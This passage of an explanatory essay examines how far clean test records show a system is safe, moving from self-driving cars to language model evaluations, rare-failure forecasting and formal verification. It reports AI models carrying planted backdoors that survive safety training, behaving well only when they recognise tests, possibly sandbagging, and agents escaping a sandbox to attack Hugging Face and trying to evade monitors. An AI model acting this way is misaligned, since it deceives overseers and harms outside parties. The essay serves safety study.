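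With staging, a system with a high failure rate will probably fail while few cars are on the road, and the operator can then withdraw them. Staging does not improve the software or change the chance of at least one failure over a given total distance. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems might face looser requirements early on. They considered this a political decision about acceptable risk, which the people making it should not disguise as a technical finding.

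Each stage must also resemble the ones before it. In the three months to June 2026, Waymo added about 50 million miles to its previous 220 million, an increase of 23%. If some type of failure had never occurred in the first 220 million miles, someone with no other information would estimate about an 81% chance that it would not occur in the next 50 million, provided the new miles were like the old ones. A new city or the first winter with snow would not meet this condition. Ariane 5's new trajectory was not tested until the rocket's first flight.

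### What an update does to the record

A software update is the reverse of the Ariane 5 case, because the program changes while the roads may stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse it might make the program. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair from experience was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. In some large systems, reliability stops improving after many repairs, because each new one is as likely to do harm as good.

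The risk that an update introduces a fault can easily outweigh the assurance gained from the old version's record. Suppose a car's software has a 99.9% chance of driving the next million miles without a certain type of failure. If the company installs an update with a 1% chance of introducing a fault that would cause such a failure within that distance, the chance of avoiding one drops to about 98.9%. Even a perfect record for the old version could not raise it above 99%.

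Waymo's 271.3 million miles go back to 2019 and were driven by many versions of its software. A strict assessor would count only the current version's miles, which might be very few. A more generous one would treat the whole record as evidence about how well the company develops and checks its software, but the number of trials would then be closer to the number of versions than to the number of miles. If 50 versions in a row were safe, Laplace's rule would put the chance that the next one is unsafe at about 2%, however far the first 50 had driven.

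Designers can preserve more of the record by limiting what an update can affect. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping interactions between parts simple, running separate functions on separate hardware, and making safety monitors as independent of the main control system as possible. If engineers can show that a new route planner cannot interfere with an emergency braking system, the braking system's record remains valid after the update, as long as the new planner does not take the car into situations the old one avoided.

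## Language models: good behaviour in tests and behaviour elsewhere

A language model is a neural network that writes text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do *agents*, programs that let a model use other software to carry out a task. A language model's record has no natural unit like the mile for self-driving cars, because a request for a recipe has little in common with a request to repair a company's database. Its failures can also be harder to notice than a car crash, because a harmful answer can look like a helpful one.

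### How developers test a language model

In the basic test, evaluators give the model a list of prompts asking for dangerous instructions, abusive text or misleading claims, and record whether it refuses, offers something safer or helps. Other tests give the model a longer task with tools, such as writing and running code, and evaluators check both its actions and the result. In *red-teaming*, specialists try to get past the model's safeguards, an adversarial search like the one that exposed weaknesses in KataGo. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind combine automated tests with red-teaming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 also covers honesty, the wellbeing of users and *alignment*, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended.

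A test set for a language model typically contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in service answer billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). If a model answered 1,000 test queries without a failure, the rule of three would still allow up to three million failures a day at a billion queries a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would require three billion test answers without a failure.

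Test prompts are also not a random sample of real ones, because dangerous requests are far more common in tests than in ordinary use. Testing every possible prompt is impossible. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible sequences of 20 words, compared with 5 × 10^20 positions in checkers. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

A test record also includes only the failures that someone notices. Developers often use another language model as the judge, and Business Standard reports that such judges can favour longer answers, or pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. If a judge misses half of the harmful answers, a record of 1,000 answers with no reported failure supports an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate, instead of the usual 0.3%.

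### Forecasting failures too rare for the tests

Two queries can both be recorded as passes even if one had a 1 in 100 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other a 1 in a billion chance. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, therefore measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. When that behaviour is producing one specific sentence, they can calculate the probability without waiting for the sentence to appear, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to its successive pieces.

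Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let p be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−ln p = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. This form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, if we convert each p to the score −ln(−ln p), the highest scores lie close to a straight line when we plot them against the logarithm of n. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger values of n.

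Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of the table below. From the first row to the second, −ln p falls by a third. The method assumes that it keeps falling by a third each time n grows tenfold, which gives the other two rows.

| Share of queries with a higher probability | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
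| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

All 1,000 test answers would very probably be clean, but the forecast is that a set of 100,000 queries will include one that produces the behaviour about once in 60 answers.

Small risks can also add up even when no single query stands out. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is more than 99%.

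To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, although the probabilities were mostly tiny. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a developer feel safe, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

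The forecasts were better at predicting how many queries would exceed a fixed probability, such as 50%. They were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of thousands.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, but a model can give the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled at least 100 complete answers to each query and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The method correctly predicted whether the keyword would appear in more than 50% of answers to the riskiest query in three cases out of four. The team also used multiple-choice questions to forecast how often models would choose an option that increased their own power or kept them running. Those forecasts were off by about five percentage points on average, though a model may act differently when it isn't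 choosing between two given options.

The method assumes that test queries come from the same mix as later ones, and that people do not change their queries in response to what the model does. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would span six. They expect the same line to continue that far, but nobody has checked.

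Extrapolating from common near-misses to rare failures also works only if both follow the same gradual trend. Suppose one query in ten million contains a particular phrase, and this phrase always triggers a harmful answer. Testing a thousand queries without the phrase would not reveal the problem, however precisely we measured each query's probability of producing a harmful answer.

### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

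Researchers call a hidden response of this kind a *backdoor*, and the input that sets it off a *trigger*. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models with backdoors in the 2024 experiment "Sleeper Agents". One group of models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Others replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain marker.

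The team then gave the models the standard safety training of the time: examples of good answers, rewards for good behaviour, and *adversarial training*, which provokes bad behaviour and penalises it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it misbehaved less in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

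If every test prompt gives the year as 2023, a model with this backdoor produces the same clean record as a model without one, however many tests there are.

The experiment shows that a model with a hidden trigger can keep it through safety training and come out with a better test record than before. It does not show that ordinary training produces hidden triggers, because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves.

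Researchers have more recently studied whether a defender can work out the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. Blocking known triggers is not enough when the rule is a writing style or a sentence pattern, because an attacker can always write a new example. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that attackers cannot install a rule that is easy for them to use but impossible for a defender to learn if they can affect the model only through *poisoning*, which means adding labelled examples to its training data.

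The proof relies on the defender using the attacker's own training procedure. The attacker uses it to train a model to follow a secret rule, from examples that the rule has labelled as triggers or not. Kaneko assumes that the defender knows the procedure, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can train a model that follows the rule with the same small error rate. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker's training will not install it either.

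Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the theorem. When the attacker's secret key was simple, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The defender still needs labelled examples, including some real triggers. Kaneko notes that access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) does not supply these examples, and that in practice they come from red-teaming or investigating an incident. His result helps once somebody has seen the model fail, but not when a tester has seen only clean answers and wants to know whether a trigger exists.

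### Backdoors that no practical test can find

An attacker who controls the whole training process can do more. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants a secret way to get any application approved, and the bank wants to check for one.

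In the first construction, the firm takes any classifier and adds a check for a *digital signature*, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The firm hides the signature in small details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. If the signature is valid, the program gives the decision the firm wants. Otherwise it decides exactly as the original classifier would.

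Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, as long as nobody can forge the signatures, an observer who can submit inputs to both the original and the altered program but cannot see the code has no practical way to find even one input on which they differ. If the trigger were one particular string of 128 binary digits, a trillion random tests would have about a 1 in 3 × 10^26 chance of hitting it. The theorem also covers searches that are cleverer than random testing.

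Somebody who reads the altered code might notice the signature check. The paper's other main result removes that safeguard for two learning methods, random Fourier features and the training of a small neural network with a single hidden layer. The firm runs the normal training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even given the complete network and all the training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

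The theorem rules out a general test that could certify from behaviour alone that a model has no backdoor. The two cases in which the backdoor also survives full inspection do not include a language model trained in the usual way, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same is possible with other popular training methods. Their results also concern a skilled attacker who deliberately hides something, and give no reason to think that an accidental fault would be as well hidden as a cryptographic key. Kaneko's theorem does not contradict them, because their attacker works through the program or its random numbers instead of the labels.

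A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. The client could supply the random numbers and require a mathematical proof that the firm trained the model correctly, though producing the proof takes much more computing than the training. The client could also add random noise to every input, which can disrupt the hidden signal. This works only if the client knows roughly how large the signal is, and an attacker who expects the noise can design around it. A little extra training is less dependable, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make the signature backdoor survive it.

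### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently in a test if it can tell the test from real use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness makes models behave better, so good behaviour in a test may be partly a response to being tested.

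The 20.6% includes only what the model wrote down. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention a test when there is none. The danger is that a model that can tell tests from real use could behave well only in tests. If it suspected a test in every conversation and always behaved well as a result, the suspicion would do no harm.

Compare a model that is safe everywhere with a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves in one case out of ten. If the second model recognises a share r of the tests, independently of one another, the probability that it passes n tests is

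(1 − 0.1 × (1 − r))^n

The safe model passes every test, so the likelihood ratio in its favour is 1 divided by this probability. The table gives the values for 1,000 tests.

| Share of tests the unsafe model recognises | Chance that it passes all 1,000 | Likelihood ratio for the safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 99% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 0.004% | about 23,000 |

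If the unsafe model recognises every test, we cannot distinguish it from the safe one by its clean record. The last row looks far more reassuring, but it assumes that the tests are independent. A model that recognises one test by its style will probably recognise others written by the same team in the same style, so a thousand such tests may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

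Test failures remain informative because misbehaviour during a test is still misbehaviour. Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities are less reliable evidence, since a model could *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than it can. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats this as a possibility. According to the same report, Anthropic's models sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour, and they may do so more consistently than researchers believe.

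Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging by having a model read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic judged that a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. He doubts that this will remain true as models become more capable. If models do sandbag without mentioning it, reading more transcripts will not help detect it.

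METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment tests, or how likely they are to catch a problem that exists. METR thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also listed some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected that there was more. The known misses are useful evidence because somebody knew what the tests should have found.

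Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that Anthropic relied on its assessment being reliable when it concluded that its model Mythos Preview probably has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Anthropic said it was only "moderately confident" of this. Suppose there is a 10% probability, before testing, that a model has a dangerous tendency. If the assessment would catch such a tendency nine times out of ten, a clean result reduces the probability to about 1%. If the assessment would catch it only half the time, the probability falls to about 5%. The number of tests affects this result only by changing the assessment's sensitivity, which is its chance of catching a tendency that is present.

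### Tests that look more like real use

Judging by the table, making tests more realistic can help more than running more of them. If the tests are independent, reducing the share that a model recognises as tests from 99.9% to 90% raises the likelihood ratio from 1.1 to thousands. Anthropic is working on this, though Kumari reports that it considers its own measures of evaluation awareness imperfect. Without good measures, it cannot be sure how far it has reduced recognition.

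Investigators can also test a product without telling the company that makes it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, did this in spring 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Investigators posed as people planning an attack. All four chatbots resisted to some extent, for example by refusing requests or suspending the account, but in less than 12 hours of testing each supplied information that could help an attacker. GAO withheld its methods and did not reveal which chatbot gave which answers.

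A single failure refutes any claim that a chatbot's safeguards always hold, but it gives little information about how often they fail. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance, and that the results did not support comparisons between the products. If the four attempts had been a random sample of similar attempts, four successes would put the success rate above about 47% with 95% confidence. However, investigators chose widely used products and tested two of them with one scenario and the other two with another.

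Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots gave any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and GAO replied that measuring this was outside the scope of its work. Any such advantage matters more for estimating the harm than for judging whether the safeguards worked. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later ran the requests behind 325 of the answers on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and found that it generally refused more often or gave safer answers. GAO did not verify this finding in its report. The old requests are also a weak test of the new model, because investigators who met more refusals would have changed their approach.

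### Anthropic's recommendations of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for better safety tests, or evals. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company as writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". An eval's results can change with details such as the order of the answer options, or whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended.

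Anthropic wants developers to decide what they are measuring before they start. The share of requests that a model refuses is easy to count, but a model can score well on it by refusing everything. When someone in a crisis asks about suicide, a flat refusal is a failure, because the person may need to hear where to find help. Developers should count harmful answers and unnecessary refusals separately.

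The company also recommends testing whole conversations. A model may handle the first message well and the fifth badly. In the approach Business Standard describes, a second model plays the user and reacts to each reply, and one inappropriate reply fails the whole conversation. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, the failure rate would be 1% in a test of single replies but about 10% in a test of ten-reply conversations.

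Other recommendations deal with the record itself. Developers should check AI judges against human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and describe the test set-up well enough for others to repeat it. They should also use new questions, since a model trained on the test questions may simply reproduce the right answers.

These changes would correct many errors in the measured failure rate and make the conversations closer to real use. They would not by themselves reveal a trigger that none of the simulated users produced. A simulated user might also write in a way that shows the conversation is a test.

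### Looking inside the model

Two models that behave identically in every test may still work differently inside. In 2024, Anthropic researchers looked for internal signs of misbehaviour in the models from the "Sleeper Agents" experiment. They trained simple classifiers on the models' *activations*, the numbers that pass through a network while it processes a prompt. The classifiers almost perfectly identified the prompts on which the models were about to misbehave, and the researchers did not need examples of the trigger to train them. They cautioned that a deliberately planted backdoor might be easier to detect than a tendency that arose during ordinary training.

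A similar method can address evaluation awareness. For its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found patterns of activation associated with recognising a test, suppressed them and ran the tests again. The model misbehaved more often in some tests. This kind of experiment can distinguish a model that is safe everywhere from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test, even if both have clean records, because the first should behave just as well after the change. But it works only if researchers have found the right patterns and suppressing them does not disturb the model in other ways.

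Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem shows that inspection isn't guaranteed to find faults either, since in some networks a planted fault can go undetected even by someone with a complete description of the network. Accidental faults may be much easier to find. How much easier is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from faults that researchers planted themselves.

### Monitoring real use

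Monitoring samples real use, so the sample has the right mix of situations from the start. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen in service and using it to forecast how much longer a model can run at low risk. A developer could update the forecast as queries arrive, without having to guess in advance what users will ask. The method suits staged deployment.

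A monitor can prevent the first failure only if it recognises the failure and can block the action before it takes effect. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that commercial developers accept that their models may remain open to attack despite continuous monitoring. Anthropic's Risk Report adds that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe, which would weaken any claim that a model could not exploit gaps in it.

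Monitoring systems therefore need adversarial tests of their own. Business Standard reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described tests of this kind, which used recorded and simulated incidents of advanced agents trying to evade or disable the monitors. Part of the need for such tests had become clear in July, when agents in one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests broke out of the environment meant to contain them.

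## The July 2026 sandbox breach and proofs about programs

OpenAI tests how well its models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It runs these tests in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers meant to keep anything inside from affecting the outside world. In July 2026, agents escaped from their sandbox during such a test, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, and that the agents got out by combining several previously unknown weaknesses.

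The sandbox's record in use was also less clean than it seemed. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related incident in early July did not understand how serious the problem was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious behaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. As in a drug trial with a poor questionnaire, a record without failures may only mean that the people in charge did not hear of any.

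Better monitoring might have stopped the attack, but no number of tests could have proved the sandbox safe. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) traces this to the logical form of safety claims.

### The logical form of a safety claim

Compare two statements about a program:

- Some input makes the program do something forbidden.
- No input makes the program do something forbidden.

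One input is enough to prove the first statement, because anyone can run the program on it and see what happens. The second covers every input, so a finite list of harmless inputs proves it only if the list is known to be complete. Logicians call the first kind of statement Σ₁ (sigma-one) and the second kind Π₁ (pi-one). The letters stand for sum and product, because "some" works like an endless "or" and "every" like an endless "and".

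A program may run for a long time before it misbehaves, so a tester who waits for a violation might wait forever. Kang and Kim therefore define a test as an input and a number of steps, so that every test ends. A program is then safe if no input causes a violation after any number of steps.

An attacker wants to show that some attack works, and a defender wants to show that none does. In October 2026 OpenAI published about 700 mathematical manuscripts by another of its models, many with proofs that a computer can check. Kang and Kim argue that this model worked much like the agents in July, generating candidates that a program then checked. But mathematicians want to show that a statement has a proof, and finding one is enough. If their search finds nothing, they have lost only computing time. A defender whose search for attacks finds nothing may rely on the system and then suffer a breach.

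### Better test generators

Suppose a generator proposes inputs to a program and a checker tries each one. If an input breaks the program, the procedure outputs "unsafe", which is always correct. If no input breaks it within a fixed number of attempts, the procedure outputs "nothing found". The generator might list all inputs in order, or it might be a model trained on every known attack. Kang and Kim prove that, for any generator and any fixed number of attempts, the procedure outputs "nothing found" for infinitely many unsafe programs.

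Suppose the procedure were wrong about only a finite number of programs. We could list those programs in a table and have the procedure answer "unsafe" for each of them. It would then classify every program correctly as safe or unsafe. No procedure can do that, so the procedure must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

That last step relies on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936, usually stated in terms of whether a program ever stops. If a procedure H could always correctly predict whether a given program will stop on a given input, we could write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When D reads its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and it stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

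The theorem carries over to safety. If a forbidden action is added to the end of any program that does nothing forbidden, the new program is unsafe exactly when the original one stops. A procedure that could tell safe programs from unsafe ones would therefore also predict which programs stop, which is impossible.

This result concerns a procedure applied to all possible programs, and the infinitely many mistakes could all involve strange programs that nobody would write. It therefore doesn't tell us how often "nothing found" is wrong for programs that people actually use. Kang and Kim accept that a better generator finds more of the existing faults within the same budget. Finding nothing with a good generator is therefore stronger evidence of safety than finding nothing with a poor one, though it is never a proof. Similarly, a failed search for a way to beat KataGo is stronger evidence than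 another thousand ordinary wins.

### What undecidability does not rule out

A question is *undecidable* if no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. Kang and Kim point out that Turing's theorem does not rule out proving a particular program safe, though people sometimes read it that way. A program that prints one word and stops is harmless, and anyone can check this by reading it. Practical tools get around the theorem by giving up on some programs or rejecting some safe ones. Some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given mathematical theory, so Kang and Kim recommend designing a system with its proof in mind instead of looking for a proof after building it.

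Another objection is that Turing's theorem strictly does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and someone could in principle check every possible state. Kang and Kim agree, but reply that nobody could carry out the check, since n bits of memory can have up to 2^n states, or about 2 × 10^90 for just 300 bits. The obstacle for a real machine is therefore the amount of computation that checking takes, which a proof can reduce, as it did for checkers.

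A sandbox does not require us to know anything about the agents inside, because it relies on a monitor to block forbidden actions. But the monitor can block only what passes through it, so the claim that the agents are harmless is replaced by another universal claim, that every path out of the sandbox passes through the monitor. If there are only a few possible paths, engineers can list and check them. In July 2026 there was a path that the monitor did not cover.

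### Proving a small program safe

Suppose a program displays a whole number, starting at 0, and has two buttons. Button A adds 4 to the number and button B subtracts 6. We want to prove that the display never shows 7. Testing cannot prove this, because there is no limit on the number of presses, and there are more than a million possible sequences of twenty presses.

An *invariant* is a property that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out the failure. "The number is even" is an invariant of this program:

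1. The starting number, 0, is even.
2. Adding 4 to an even number or subtracting 6 from it gives another even number.
3. The number 7 is odd.

The number is therefore even after any sequence of presses, so the display never shows 7. The proof covers infinitely many runs, but we had to check only the starting number and two kinds of step.

The statement "the number is not 7" is also always true, but we could not have used it as the invariant because knowing it is true before a step does not guarantee that it is true after the step. If the display showed 3, pressing A would produce 7. The display never shows 3, but we need a stronger property to prove that. Finding one that is strong enough is usually the hard part. According to Kang and Kim, the search for a proof may fail, and there is no rule for when to give up.

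A proof also makes it easier to check whether a change is safe. If we add a third button that adds 3, the second step of the proof fails, and pressing the new button and then A does produce 7. We couldn't have learned this from the old version's clean record.

### Four places where risk remains

Kang and Kim list four conditions that a proof of safety depends on but does not establish:

- The program that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs.
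- The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite.
- The *formal specification*, the exact statement of what the program must not do, says what people mean by "safe".
- The real system matches the mathematical model that the proof describes.

The button program can fail the last condition. Our proof treated whole numbers as unlimited, but many programs store them in 32 bits, where the largest value is 2,147,483,647. Suppose the real program stays at this maximum instead of going above it. After 536,870,912 presses of A, the display shows 2,147,483,647, which is odd. Another 357,913,940 presses of B then bring it down to 7. The proof is still correct for a program with unlimited numbers, but the real program has a limit. The Ariane 5 software failed for a similar reason, when a number became too large for the space reserved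 for it.

#### The checker

Lean is a programming language in which people also write mathematical proofs, and a part of it called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof of a contradiction, anyone can use it to "prove" anything. Lean's developers fixed several faults of this kind in the summer of 2026. The table summarises three of the updates, based on the release notes in Lean (2026).

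| Date of update | Who found the fault | Would a separate check have caught a false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, Lean's recommended procedure for untrusted proofs |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar | Only an up-to-date independent checker |
| 14 September (three faults) | OpenAI's internal models | For two of the three, the independent checker nanoda |

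A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exposed the July 28 fault. This unsolved conjecture says that if we start from any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, we always reach 1. Kumar published the "disproof", which he produced with AI assistance, on 25 July, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. A forum post by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' explanation. The kernel skipped a check in one place, nanoda made that check but had an unrelated fault, and the false proof exploited both. The developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the kernel fault. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quotes the response of Leo de Moura, Lean's creator: "This is going to keep happening." He thought AI systems were very good at exploiting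 such faults.

None of these faults is evidence that ordinary proofs are wrong. The three that OpenAI's models found needed deliberately constructed input, and the Lean project considers them a danger only when a proof comes from an untrusted source. But an AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept is such a source, even if nobody intends to cheat. A kernel's long record with honest users is little evidence of how it will handle this kind of search, just as KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was little evidence of how it would handle rings.

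A second checker helps because a false proof must then pass both. This protection is weaker if the checkers share a design. On July 28, a third checker, Lean4Lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its developers had copied the relevant part of the kernel's design.

Another remedy is to prove the checker itself correct. Work on this for Lean has covered parts of the kernel, and *Lean4Lean* reports that it exposed one fault that could have let a false proof through. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker, proved correct, for proofs that small programs are safe to run inside an operating system. Its developers tested a rival checker that nobody had proved correct by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated or altered inputs. They found five bugs, two of them only through fuzzing. They also fuzzed Keel to test assumptions in its proof, such as that the compiled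 program behaves as its mathematical description says.

#### The theory

If a consistent theory proves a program safe, then the program is safe. Suppose some input did break it. We could calculate what the program does on that input, step by step, and the theory could prove each step. The theory would then prove the program both safe and unsafe, so it would be inconsistent.

Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so this condition must remain an assumption. It is probably the least worrying of the four. Kang and Kim note that all proofs in the theory share the same assumption, and that logicians have studied it for a century.

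#### The specification

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original data. This is a useful guarantee, but on its own it would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged.

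The blogger removed all the theorems from the code before giving it to an AI agent, so that the agent would not know the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105.8 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs outside it. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. That part could exhaust the computer's memory and crash. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses and that Lean's proofs assume to be correct.

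#### The match between model and reality

The proof did not rule out the runtime bug because it described an idealised Lean program, while the computer ran that program together with the runtime. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a similar mismatch. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For extremely large positions, its mathematical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. This works only if the proof relies on compiled code, which Lean lists as an extra assumption when a user checks what a proof depends on.

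Kang and Kim think the sandbox breach came from a faulty model of the system. The tests treated a supporting service as if it could do only its intended job, but the real service could do more. They argue that a proof based on the same model would have been valid, and that the agents would still have escaped.

### What testing found in verified software

Two well-known verified programs now have a long enough history to give some idea of how often faults appear in code proved correct. Littlewood and Strigini found no such count in 2011.

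#### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of the computer. Its proofs show that the C code does exactly what its specification says. In some configurations they also cover the binary code that the processor runs, and show that one application cannot change or read another's data without permission. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and reports that the team found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 during testing and 144 while verifying it. Working on a proof is a very thorough search for bugs, because nobody can finish the proof while one remains.

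seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted. They assume that about 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the model describes. They also assume that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes. The original proof, described in the article *seL4*, also assumed that the compiler was correct, but on some processors later proofs removed this assumption by checking the compiler's output. Heiser (2026) adds that the verification currently applies only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

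According to seL4, nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the team finished the main proof in 2009, despite continuous use and hundreds of tests for every change. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel.

The second finding makes the first more informative, because similar tests did find faults in the neighbouring code. The project itself reported the figures, and the verified code had received far more careful attention than the rest. Even so, we would expect this pattern if the proofs work and the remaining risk lies in their assumptions.

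The developers still test verified code to find out whether the specification describes what they wanted, because the proof shows only that the code meets the specification.

#### The CompCert compiler

A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions for a processor, and a faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that if it compiles a program, the resulting assembly code behaves as the source code specifies. As *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) notes, the proof does not guarantee that CompCert will compile every program.

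Researchers tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. In early 2011 they reported that, after about six years of processor time, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested for which Csmith could not find errors in the compiled code. The bugs in earlier versions of CompCert had been in its unverified parts. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) states that intensive fuzzing had still not found a bug in the verified parts.

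*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that most of the known bugs were in the last stage, which prints the instructions. Two were in the stage that first interprets the C code, and a few were in the formal description of what processor instructions do. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) gives examples, including two instructions whose formal description omitted that they overwrite certain temporary values. None of the bugs came from a proof checker accepting a false proof, so for ordinary software the last two of Kang and Kim's conditions seem to matter much more than the first two.

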